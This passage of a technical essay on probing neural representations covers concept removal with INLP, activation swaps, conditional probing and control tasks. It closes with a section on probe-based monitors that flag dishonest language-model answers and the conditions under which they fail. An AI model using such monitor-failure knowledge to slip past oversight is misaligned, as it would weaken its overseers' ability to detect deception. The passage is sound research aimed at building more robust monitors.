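In the first four-point example, the projection makes a classifier that ignored the concept depend on it. The classifier predicts the task label from the sign of the task feature. The best probe weighted both features equally, so the projection changes the task feature to (*z*_m − *z*_p)/2. All four points keep the right sign, so the classifier's accuracy is still 100%. But its score for the point (2, −5) is now 3.5, and changing the concept feature from −5 to 1 would lower that score to 0.5. A new example at (2, 3) would get a score of −0.5 and the wrong label.

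The theorem has three parts:

- If the probe uses both kinds of feature, the first projection mixes them. Later projections cannot undo this, because a projection sends many different representations to the same point and so has no inverse.
- If the probe uses only task features, the first projection damages them and leaves the concept features intact. Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely, since the task features would have to predict the concept perfectly on the training data.
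- Each further projection shortens the representations, as long as the new probe points in a direction that earlier projections have not already removed and that the representations still occupy. After enough steps, INLP can reduce every representation to zero.

In the four-point example, the first projection puts all the points on a single line, and a second projection along that line would map them all to the same point.

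### Testing removal on clean classifiers

Kumar and colleagues propose a sanity check for removal methods in which the method is applied to a clean classifier, one that doesn't use the concept. Removing the concept should not affect this classifier's accuracy. They froze the encoder and final layer of each clean classifier and ran INLP with probing data at different values of κ.

On MultiNLI, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance at every κ except 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets it fell below 60%, again except at κ = 0.5. Under amnesic probing, these falls would count as evidence that the classifiers used negation, gender and race.

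In these experiments, INLP ran for about 20 steps, and each step removed one of RoBERTa's 768 dimensions. This was enough because the final layer depends on a single weighted sum, and the probes' directions pointed towards its weight vector. The representations did not shrink to zero, presumably because most of their content was unrelated to either label.

Researchers usually delete directions until probes predict the concept no better than chance, and this rule is likely to damage the task features. At κ = 0.9 with balanced labels, a probe that uses only the task features predicts the concept with about 90% accuracy. To bring probes down to chance, a researcher must therefore keep deleting directions until the task features no longer predict the concept.

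On Synthetic-Text, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every κ, including 0.5, although it fell faster when κ was higher. Correlation between the labels is therefore not the only cause of the drop. Lemma 3.1 depends on where the nearest examples lie, so it allows mixing even in balanced data.

Stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy begins to fall can leave a classifier more dependent on the concept than it was before. Kumar and colleagues tested this on Synthetic-Text, where they could add or delete the padding words that determine sentence length. The original classifier did not depend on sentence length. At κ = 0.8, when accuracy first dropped, changing the padding in the input altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

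Retraining the final layer after each projection reduced the damage by letting the layer use any task information that remained. Accuracy still fell by more than 20% on Synthetic-Text, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE when κ was above 0.8. On Synthetic-Text at κ = 0.8, the effect of padding when accuracy first dropped was about 10 points instead of 25.

A fall in accuracy after INLP is therefore weak evidence of use when the labels are correlated. If accuracy does not fall, the final layer probably did not depend on the deleted directions. But the deletion may have been incomplete, or an earlier layer may already have used the concept. In the bracket-matching transformers of Sharma and colleagues, attention appeared to have already used distance, and deleting it from the final layer's output had little effect.

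### Comparing accuracy between groups

Kumar and colleagues used the spuriousness score to judge adversarial removal. The score is computed from only predictions and true labels. If a classifier is 60% accurate in the minority groups and a clean classifier is 90% accurate there, the score is |1 − 0.60/0.90| = 0.33.

Kumar and colleagues checked the score on Synthetic-Text against the direct test, the change in predicted probability when they add or delete padding. Among adversarially trained classifiers, the correlation between the two measures was 0.83 (p = 0.04) with 10% of labels flipped at random and 0.95 (p = 0.003) with 30% flipped. These results are encouraging, but the p-values correspond to only six data points each, presumably one for each value of κ. The researchers could not repeat this check on real text.

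A classifier can score high without using the concept. INLP may destroy a classifier's task features and leave it 50% accurate in every group. Its score against a clean classifier with 90% accuracy is then 0.44, higher than in the example above, although its output no longer depends on anything useful. Reporting accuracy in the majority groups would distinguish the two cases. If accuracy is 98% there and 60% in the minority groups, the classifier probably relies on the concept or on something correlated with it. If both figures are near 50%, the classifier is bad at the task in all groups.

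Because the score takes an absolute value, a classifier that uses negation as evidence against contradiction can get the same score as one that is just better at the task. Either classifier scores 0.06 if it is 95% accurate in the minority groups.

A low score does not rule out use either. Accuracy depends only on the final answer, so a concept can shift the predicted probabilities without affecting the score. The result also depends on the clean classifier chosen for comparison. A clean classifier trained only on sentences without negation words may do poorly on sentences that contain them because those words are unfamiliar, which would make the classifier under test look better.

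### Changing the concept in the input

An input counterfactual is an edited version of an input in which only the concept differs. The researcher runs the classifier on both versions and compares the outputs. If the edit changes nothing else, any difference in output is an effect of the concept, regardless of correlations in the data. Kumar and colleagues treat this as the ideal test and use it wherever they can edit the concept reliably, which in their experiments means the padding in Synthetic-Text.

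With ordinary text, the edit needs to remove the negation word without changing the meaning. Replacing "no" with "a" in "there is no clash about art" also removes the contradiction. "There isn't any clash about art" is a better edit because it keeps the meaning, and "isn't" is not on the list of negation words that defines the concept. If the predicted probability of contradiction falls after this edit, the classifier was responding to the word "no".

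If the probability stays the same after the edit, the classifier may still respond to negation in general, because the edited sentence is also negative. The edit tests whether the classifier uses the concept as the label defines it, which may be narrower than the concept the researcher has in mind.

Several edits of each kind would also help separate the effect of the concept from the effect of unusual wording. Researchers need to record both the size and the direction of each change. If an edit raises the probability by 20 points for half the sentences and lowers it by 20 points for the rest, the average change is zero even though the classifier uses the concept.

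People can write such pairs by hand or produce them with rules. Kumar and colleagues also recommend them for training, because a network that learns to give both versions the same representation need not encode the concept. The success of this training depends on whether the edits cover all the ways the concept can appear. Researchers turned to changing representations instead in large part because they lacked suitable edits for concepts such as an author's gender.

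Input counterfactuals also don't show where in the network the effect occurs. If deleting a word changes the output, the network as a whole uses that word, but the information may reach the output without passing through the direction that a probe found in a middle layer.

### Swapping activations

An activation swap tests a particular part of the network. At one layer, the researcher replaces some of the activations for one input with those from another, runs the later layers as usual, and compares the new output with the original. Huang and Chang did this by copying vectors between images.

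In the simplest version, the researcher replaces the whole activation vector at one position. Sharma and colleagues did this with a small transformer trained to make verbs agree in number with their subjects, in sentences with up to three distracting nouns between the two. At the verb's position, they copied activations from runs on intact sentences into runs on corrupted ones. This never restored the right answer when they copied the vector before the second layer's attention step, but always did when they copied it after. When they blocked attention from the verb to the subject in that layer, accuracy fell to chance in three of the four models they trained.

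These swaps show where the information needed for the answer arrives, but not which property of the vector was responsible, because a swap moves everything in the vector together. The choice of inputs therefore matters when labels are correlated. In balanced data with κ = 0.9, a random pair with a negation word is a contradiction and a random pair without one is not in 81% of cases. A swap between two such pairs would transfer the task label as well as the concept, so the two inputs should have the same task label.

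A researcher can also swap only the component along one direction *u* of length 1, which changes *z*_A to

*z*_A + (*u* · *z*_B − *u* · *z*_A)*u*.

Matching the task labels does not solve the problem if *u* comes from a probe that mixes concept and task features. The original four-point example shows this with a clean classifier that uses only the sign of the task feature. The points (2, 1) and (2, −5) have the same task label and opposite concept labels. Swapping only the concept feature turns the first point into the second and leaves the classifier's score at 2. But swapping along the maximum-margin probe, which weights both features equally, turns (2, 1) into (−1, −2). The score falls to −1, so the predicted class changes even though the classifier never used the concept.

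### Interventions on truth and categories

*Decodability is Not Causality* divides the direction of a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B into smaller pieces to find out which ones matter. The researchers gave the model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it chose "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384.

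Researchers ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each feature. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

The researchers then deleted sets of features and counted how often the answer changed. Deleting 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers, and deleting 54 changed 27%. Deleting features that only the probe ranked highly changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes were not a sign of general breakdown.

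The shared features changed more answers partly because the researchers chose them for their estimated effect on the answer. The difference was also smaller on held-out data, where the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. Even the probe-only features changed several times as many answers as random features did, so it would be wrong to call them unused. But in this study, a large weight in the probe was a poor guide to how much a feature affected the output. Features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and how active they were changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features most aligned with the probe.

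Deleting the shared features also did not make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, the deletion changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The features appear to make the model more likely to answer "True", whether or not that answer is correct.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* uses an intervention that replaces one concept with another instead of only deleting one. For the prompt "Paris is part of", the researchers subtracted a direction for belonging to France, added one for belonging to Germany, and checked whether "Germany" became more probable than "France". Averaged over five subject areas, this worked 56% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length.

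In Qwen3 14B, where control was weak, the directions for categories of living things identified the right category with 80% accuracy but changed the answer as intended only 12% of the time. Directions fitted in one subject area often still identified categories in another but controlled the answers there much less.

A low success rate could mean that the model doesn't use the direction, or that the researchers pushed too weakly or found only part of the relevant representation. A high success rate shows that the direction can control the output, but the model may not normally rely on it. Better evidence comes from effects the researchers did not directly produce. After they edited Llama 3.1 8B's representation of Tiberias to change its country from Israel to Morocco, the model also placed it in Northern Africa instead of Western Asia, and in Africa instead of Asia. Other parts of the model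 had apparently used the altered information, though such edits often failed.

### Completeness and selectivity

An intervention on a concept should change the concept fully and leave everything else unchanged. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call these requirements completeness and selectivity, and measure them with validation probes. They train these probes on separate data in which the properties of interest are independent, so that a probe for one property gains nothing by relying on another.

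If an intervention is meant to change a noun from singular to plural, and a validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the intervention is meant to remove number altogether, the probe should give singular and plural a probability of 0.5 each. Completeness is then 1 minus twice the distance from 0.5, so a probability of 0.8 gives 0.4. Selectivity measures how little the prediction for another property changes. It is 1 minus the change as a share of the largest possible change. If the other property's probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the change is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, and selectivity is 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either one is low.

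Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the model must choose between "locks" and "lock". They intervened on the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and measured selectivity using the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). The table shows the most reliable setting of each method in BERT's final layer.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
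|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Changes the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Changes the value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Changes the value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but pushes each representation to the opposite side of their boundaries instead of deleting the directions. The nonlinear methods use the gradients of a small neural-network probe to move the representation towards one where the probe predicts the desired value, while keeping it within a fixed distance of the original. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. A newer method in *Inference Time Causal Probing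 in LLMs* (2026) reached perfect completeness on Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M, and was more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD in most of the grammatical tests.

Canby and colleagues conclude that the worst problems affect removal methods, and that earlier critics were wrong to attribute them to all interventions that use probes. They also object that Kumar and colleagues, among others, showed only whether a retrained model could use a concept, not whether the existing model does. That objection does not apply to the main INLP experiments on clean classifiers, which froze both the encoder and the final layer.

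Their results also do little to answer the central criticism of INLP. Kumar and colleagues object that INLP damages task features, which is a failure of selectivity. In the table, the removal methods are the most selective, and AlterRep ranks higher because it is more complete. A method that changes the concept fully but also changes task features can still produce a false positive.

The low completeness of the removal methods may partly reflect how Canby and colleagues measured it. They point out that every English noun in such a sentence is either singular or plural, so no real input has a representation without number. The validation probes were never trained on such a representation and might not assign it a probability of 0.5.

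Selectivity is also limited because it covers only the properties that someone has chosen to measure. For a contradiction classifier, the most important of these would be the task label. In the BERT experiment, the task label can't be measured separately, because the correct verb form always matches the subject's number, so the two labels are perfectly aliased (κ = 1). With most settings, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy in the final layer from 98.6% to almost zero, as expected if BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb. But a probe in the final layer may also be detecting the verb form that BERT is about to produce, and changing that would have the same effect.

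### Can a swap create its own pathway?

Even if swapping activations along a direction changes the output exactly as expected, the result may not show how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a swap can switch on a pathway that is inactive for ordinary inputs.

Suppose a representation has a task feature *z*_m, a concept feature *z*_p, and a third number *d* that is zero for every real input. Let the final layer compute

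*s* = *z*_m + 2*d*.

The concept has no weight, so the classifier doesn't use it. Two inputs with the same task label and opposite concepts have representations (−1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Swapping *z*_p alone or *d* alone doesn't change the score. But swapping along the direction that weights *z*_p and *d* equally changes the first representation to (−1, 0, 1) and raises its score from −1 to 1.

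The concept feature supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the inactive feature carries that difference to the output. A researcher who searches for the direction with the largest effect may well choose this one and conclude that the classifier uses the concept. Makelov and colleagues found such effects in language models on two tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and recalling facts. They did not reject swaps in general, and described a case where earlier work on the model's internal mechanism supported the result of a swap.

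Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad. They showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, including ones Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their swaps.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an explanation of a model. If the aim is to find a direction that controls the output, the combined direction in the example succeeds. But the swap doesn't show whether the model uses the concept, because it changes *d* as well as the concept's part of the representation.

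In practice, nobody knows in advance which directions are normally inactive. One useful check is to compare the altered representation with those that real inputs produce. In the example it resembles none of them, because *d* is never 1 for a real input. Another check, where possible, is to edit the concept in the text and see whether the output changes as it does when the representation is altered. For the classifier above, such an edit would change *z*_p but leave *d* at zero, so the output would stay the same.

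## Measuring what a representation adds beyond the task label

Researchers can use probes alone to estimate how much information a representation contains about a concept beyond what the task label provides, but not to determine whether a classifier uses the concept. A raw probe score mixes this additional information with what the label already provides. The measures below try to separate the two, but each depends on assumptions that can fail.

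### Scoring within task classes

The most direct remedy is to compare only examples that have the same task label. Let *n*₁₁ be the number of examples with task label 1 that have the concept, and *n*₁₀ the number with task label 1 that lack it. Define *n*₀₁ and *n*₀₀ in the same way for task label 0. The conditional AUROC, as He and colleagues define it, is

conditional AUROC = *v*₁ × AUROC₁ + *v*₀ × AUROC₀,

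where AUROC₁ and AUROC₀ are the probe's scores within each task class, *v*₁ = *n*₁₁*n*₁₀ / (*n*₁₁*n*₁₀ + *n*₀₁*n*₀₀), and *v*₀ = 1 − *v*₁. The product *n*₁₁*n*₁₀ is the number of ways to pair an example that has the concept with one that lacks it inside class 1, so each class counts in proportion to the comparisons it supplies.

A score built from the task label alone gives every example in a class the same value. Every comparison within a class is then a tie, which counts as half, so both AUROCs are 0.5 however strongly the task and concept labels are correlated. If the score is a noisy version of the task label, both AUROCs are still 0.5, apart from sampling error, as long as the noise is unrelated to the concept within each class.

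A representation can still carry information about the concept beyond the task label when the conditional AUROC is 0.5. The probe may be too weak to find it, or a score above 0.5 in one class may cancel a score below 0.5 in the other. In the earlier example of a representation that records only whether the two labels differ, the AUROC is 1 in one class and 0 in the other. He and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the AUROC for each class separately. They also gave the probes the true task label, which lets a nonlinear probe read the representation differently in each class.

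The weights can make the score depend heavily on very few examples. In the chest X-ray data, each test fold had 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, and 3,174 with neither. Those 34 images account for slightly more than half of all within-class comparisons. He and colleagues estimated how high the score could go by chance when the concept labels carried no signal, and required the result to exceed 0.578 for the X-rays and 0.523 for the celebrity photographs.

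Scoring within classes also assumes that the label captures everything the task involves. Doctors are more likely to insert a tube when a large part of the lung has collapsed. A representation that encodes the size of the collapse would predict which patients with the same yes-or-no diagnosis have tubes, even if it did not encode the tubes themselves. Whether this counts as leakage depends on whether the size of the collapse is part of the task.

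### Balanced training and balanced testing

Another remedy is to make the four combinations of task and concept labels equally common in the probe's training data, its test data or both. The choice affects what researchers learn.

Suppose a representation contains the task label and a negation detector that is right 70% of the time, whatever the task label. A researcher trains a probe with κ = 0.9. When the task label and the detector conflict, the task label is more likely to be right, so the best probe follows it on every example. This probe scores 50% on a balanced test set, and the researcher might conclude that the representation has no information about negation. If the researcher also balances the training data, the task label no longer predicts negation, so the best probe follows the detector and scores 70%. Balancing the training data therefore gives a better idea of what the representation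 contains than balancing the test set alone, which only shows what this probe relies on.

The opposite mistake is to train the probe on balanced data and test it on correlated data. The probe may still give some weight to task features because they widen its margin, and the correlation in the test data would then raise its accuracy.

A researcher can balance the test without discarding data by averaging the accuracies of the four groups, but balancing the training set can mean discarding most of the images. Only 170 of the 19,237 chest X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung, so a training set with four equal groups and no repeated images could have at most 680. Giving the rare images more weight would keep the rest of the data, but the probe would still have only 170 distinct examples of that combination.

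A dataset described as "balanced" is often balanced only on the concept label. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with between 1 and 10 positive examples. For the five best probes, adding many negative examples raised the average AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Their test sets were half positive and half negative. This design is sensible for studying scarce data, but it doesn't address correlated labels. With κ = 0.9 and a balanced concept label, predicting the concept from the task label alone still gives 90% accuracy.

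Von Klinski and colleagues' lie detector shows how much the training data can matter. It passed the formatting test perfectly, while an earlier probe had an AUROC of only 0.105. The two were trained on the same kinds of data, except that the lie detector's data also included one more topic and the questions that demanded a false answer.

### Adding the representation to the task label

Conditional probing keeps the correlated data and gives the probe the task label as an input. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train two probes in *Conditional probing*. One receives a baseline *B* and a row of zeros in place of the representation, and the other receives *B* and the representation. The difference between their scores measures what the representation adds beyond *B*. In the original experiments, *B* was a fixed vector for each word, but when task and concept labels are correlated, it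 should be the task label.

In conditional probing, the second probe already has the task label, so the representation has to supply only the information about the concept that the label lacks. Probing *B* and *z* separately and subtracting the scores can instead give a negative number, because a representation that has lost part of the task label but gained a weak signal of the concept may score below the baseline.

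Hewitt and colleagues score the probes by log-loss. If a probe gives the correct answer probability *p*, its loss on that example is −log₂ *p* bits. The gain is

gain = *H*_V(*y*_p | *y*_m) − *H*_V(*y*_p | *y*_m, *z*),

where *H*_V is the lowest average loss that any probe in a chosen family V can reach, such as the linear probes. They call the result usable information. If V contained every possible function, the gain would equal the conditional leakage, I(*z*; *y*_p | *y*_m). The restriction is deliberate: an encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the original does, but a linear probe cannot get at it.

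Log-loss reflects signals that accuracy misses, because it depends on the probability the probe assigns as well as its guess. When κ is 0.9, the noisy negation detector described earlier leaves the best accuracy at 90% but lowers the best average loss from 0.47 to 0.32 bits, because the probe can be more confident where it is more likely to be right.

The measured gain also depends on the choice of V. A linear probe that takes the task label as an extra input applies the same direction to both task classes, so it can miss a concept that the representation encodes differently in each. Training a separate probe for each class avoids this, but each probe then has less training data. With few examples, the larger probe may also overfit and do worse on new data than the baseline probe, making the measured gain negative.

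In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, conditioning on a baseline narrowed the gap between two layers of ELMo, an early language model. With separate probes, the first contextual layer appeared to hold 0.20 bits more information about parts of speech than the word vectors did, and the second layer 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing, with the word vectors as the baseline, gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Much of the apparent gap arose because the second layer had lost word information, not because it added less.

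### Floors and ceilings

A gain is hard to judge without knowing how large it could have been. Garg pairs the floor, what a declared set of simple inputs can predict, with a ceiling, the best prediction possible from the whole input. The normalised score is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The normalised score is the share of the gap between the floor and the ceiling that the probe recovers. One of Garg's examples is scGPT, a model of gene activity in individual cells. The probe's target was a measure of how precisely the data determine a gene's activity, which depends partly on how thoroughly each cell was sequenced, which is known, and partly on biological variation, which the model has to infer. In one dataset, the probe's R² was 0.81, the floor from sequencing alone was 0.60, and the ceiling was 0.97, so the normalised score was 0.21/0.37, or 57%. In another, the probe's R²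 was only 0.57, but the floor was 0.13 and the ceiling was again 0.97, so the normalised score was 52%. scGPT recovered about the same share of the available information in both datasets, even though the raw scores were very different.

For the four published language-model studies mentioned earlier, Garg computed the floor from the input text, without using a language model. The table shows the main results, as R² for places and accuracy for everything else. Where it gives two scores for places, they come from the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2.

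| What the probe predicts | Source of the floor | Floor | Probe | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | Spelling of the name | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.91 | 70%, 77% |
| Location of places in New York City | Spelling of the name | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.36 | −17%, 4% |
| Othello board as black, white or empty (linear probe) | Who placed each disc | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello board as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | Who placed each disc | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
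| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Wording | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| User's age, gender, education or status | Wording | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 | Too little room to judge |

The claim that Llama-2 represents geography holds for places worldwide but not for places in New York, where names often include a borough or a number and spelling alone predicts location about as well as the activations do. The claim that the Othello model represents the board holds if the board is described from the point of view of the player to move. Players flip each other's discs during the game, and a linear probe for black and white did worse than a baseline that ignored the flips.

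The truth result holds where probes transfer between topics. It means little within the number-comparison datasets, because wording alone predicts truth in them with 97% to 99% accuracy. For user attributes, every published probe meant for reading them scored within the floor's margin of error. Language models playing the users wrote conversations that revealed each attribute, so these scores cannot show whether the probed model represents its user.

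These normalised scores are approximate. Among the language models, Garg could estimate the ceiling only for Othello, where the moves determine the board, and set it to 1 for the others. That lowers any positive score, and a better text classifier would lower it further by raising the floor. The normalised score also depends on which inputs the researcher includes in the floor, so Garg recommends declaring them before looking at the probe's score.

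The ceiling matters most when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, which required inferring how much the true effects varied between studies, and then tested them on noisier studies. The noisier studies contained less information, so the gap between floor and ceiling for the key quantity shrank from 0.62 to 0.33. The conditional gain with linear probes fell too, from 0.58 to 0.31. The normalised score, with the floor's inputs added to the probe, was 0.95 on both the original and the noisier studies. Without the ceiling, the fall in conditional gain would have suggested that the representation had lost about half its information.

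A probe can recover the same share of the available information while the model's answers get worse. The normalised score stayed steady as the largest transformer's error rose from 3% above an ideal estimator's to about twice the ideal estimator's. Some of this increase may have been unavoidable, because the ideal estimator knew the hidden variation.

### What control tasks measure

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to test whether a probe had learned the concept from its own training data instead of reading it from the representation. Researchers sometimes treat them as a general safeguard against misleading probe scores. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained a second probe to predict these tags. Since the tags have no pattern, the probe can succeed only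 by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network was barely more accurate on real tags but far better at memorising, which makes its accuracy weaker evidence about ELMo.

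Control tasks do not correct for label correlation. If a representation contains only a tweet's mood, the labels are balanced and κ = 0.8, a probe predicts gender with 80% accuracy. On a control task that gives each tweet a random label based on its first word, the probe scores about 50%, because mood does not identify the word. The probe's selectivity is therefore about 30 points, which looks excellent even though the representation contains nothing about gender beyond mood.

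Researchers have also disputed whether control tasks isolate a probe's capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table that returns each word's tag from training solves the control task without learning any parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task's random tags dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. The control score therefore depends on both the probe and how easily words can be identified from the representation.

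### An audit of 2,000 tweets

Suppose a network classifies tweets as cheerful or gloomy, and a researcher trains a probe to test whether the network's representation reveals the author's gender. The researcher then applies the probe to 2,000 new tweets.

| | Written by women | Written by men |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheerful** | 800 tweets; probe predicts "woman" for 720 | 200 tweets; probe predicts "woman" for 140 |
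| **Gloomy** | 300 tweets; probe predicts "woman" for 90 | 700 tweets; probe predicts "woman" for 105 |

Guessing "woman" for every cheerful tweet and "man" for every gloomy one is correct for 1,500 of the 2,000 tweets, so the label-only baseline is 75%. The probe is correct for 720 + 60 + 90 + 595 = 1,465 tweets, or 73.3%.

Within each mood, however, the probe distinguishes women from men. Among cheerful tweets, it predicts "woman" for 90% of women and 70% of men. For yes-or-no predictions, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these rates, or 0.600. Among gloomy tweets, the rates are 30% and 15%, so the AUROC is 0.575. There are 800 × 200 = 160,000 comparisons among cheerful tweets and 300 × 700 = 210,000 among gloomy ones. Weighting the two AUROCs by these counts gives a conditional AUROC of 0.586.

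| Measure | Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only baseline | 75.0% accuracy, AUROC 0.753 | Mood alone can produce scores this high |
| Raw probe score | 73.3% accuracy, AUROC 0.732 | None about information beyond mood |
| Score within moods | AUROC 0.600 and 0.575 | The representation contains information related to gender that mood does not supply |
| Gain from adding the probe's prediction to mood | No change in accuracy, 0.027 bits | The additional information is weak and never changes the best guess |

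The raw AUROC hides the leakage because only 37% of its comparisons between a woman and a man involve tweets with the same mood. The within-mood differences are too large to be chance. For cheerful tweets, the gap of 20 percentage points is almost six times its standard error.

For the last row, the researcher predicts gender from both the mood and the probe's prediction. If a tweet is cheerful, a prediction of "woman" raises the probability that a woman wrote it from 80% to 84%, and a prediction of "man" lowers it to 57%. If a tweet is gloomy, a prediction of "woman" raises the probability from 30% to 46%, and a prediction of "man" lowers it to 26%. The best guess is therefore still "woman" for cheerful tweets and "man" for gloomy ones, whatever the probe predicts. In practice, the researcher should estimate these probabilities on separate tweets. The whole representation may add more information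 than this probe's yes-or-no predictions do.

A normalised score based on accuracy would not reveal the leakage. With the 75% accuracy from mood alone as the baseline and 100% as the maximum, the score is (73.3 − 75)/(100 − 75), or about −7%.

The audit does not show whether the representation encodes gender itself or a topic that women and men write about at different rates. The researcher could test this by comparing tweets with the same mood and topic. The audit also does not show whether the mood classifier uses any of this information, and finding out requires an intervention.

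### Monitoring and explanation

For some purposes, it does not matter whether the network uses what a probe decodes. A hospital that shares representations has to worry about anything a recipient could infer from them. A monitor is a probe that runs alongside a model and raises an alarm when, for example, an answer appears dishonest. It can be useful even if the activations it reads have no effect on the answer, as long as their relation to dishonesty holds in deployment.

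A probe for gender cannot explain why a classifier called a tweet gloomy unless changing the gender information would change the classifier's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* excludes probing on its own from its definition of research on model mechanisms. As Huang and Chang note, copying activations can show that they affect a prediction without showing what information they carry, so an explanation needs evidence of both.

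The main objection to relying on decodability for monitoring is that a monitor that detects a correlate will fail when the correlation changes. Suppose the probe from the tweet audit is applied, with no change to it or the network, to data where the proportions are reversed, with 200 women and 800 men among the cheerful tweets and 700 women and 300 men among the gloomy ones. If its accuracy within each of the four groups stays the same, its overall accuracy falls from 73.3% to 44.3%, which is worse than chance.

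Recent work on language models suggests this is a practical concern. Several of the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested fell below chance when truth no longer coincided with obedience. *Position* (2026) applied published deception probes to harmless text with false or deceptive-sounding content, such as open sarcasm, an actor rehearsing a line and a translation of someone else's lie. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive, which suggests they were responding to wording and framing more than to an intent to deceive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

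Probes can also degrade when the data change but the model stays the same. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes moved from one collection of maths problems to another had an AUROC of 0.630. Probes that used each activation's relation to a fixed set of reference examples reached 0.753. On a safety-monitoring task the two kinds were about equal, at 0.783 and 0.779, possibly because the reference examples were less similar to the new data.

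There is good evidence that a probe can keep working after ordinary changes in its input. Ravulapalli and colleagues fitted probes to detect when a model had matched a name to the wrong task, then froze them. In all six models, the probes remained better than the model's own confidence when the experimenters changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference. The average advantage was 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.136), and it persisted in five of the six models when two of these changes were combined. But none of the changes was designed to reverse a correlation between the target and another label, and the lie detectors failed under that kind of reversal.

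A developer can test for that failure before deployment by scoring the monitor on the minority groups, where the target and its suspected correlate disagree. The test should use the frozen probe that the developer will deploy. Jayabahu recommends reporting a frozen probe's score alongside those of refitted ones. For a monitor, the frozen score matters more, because nobody will have labels to refit the probe when conditions change.
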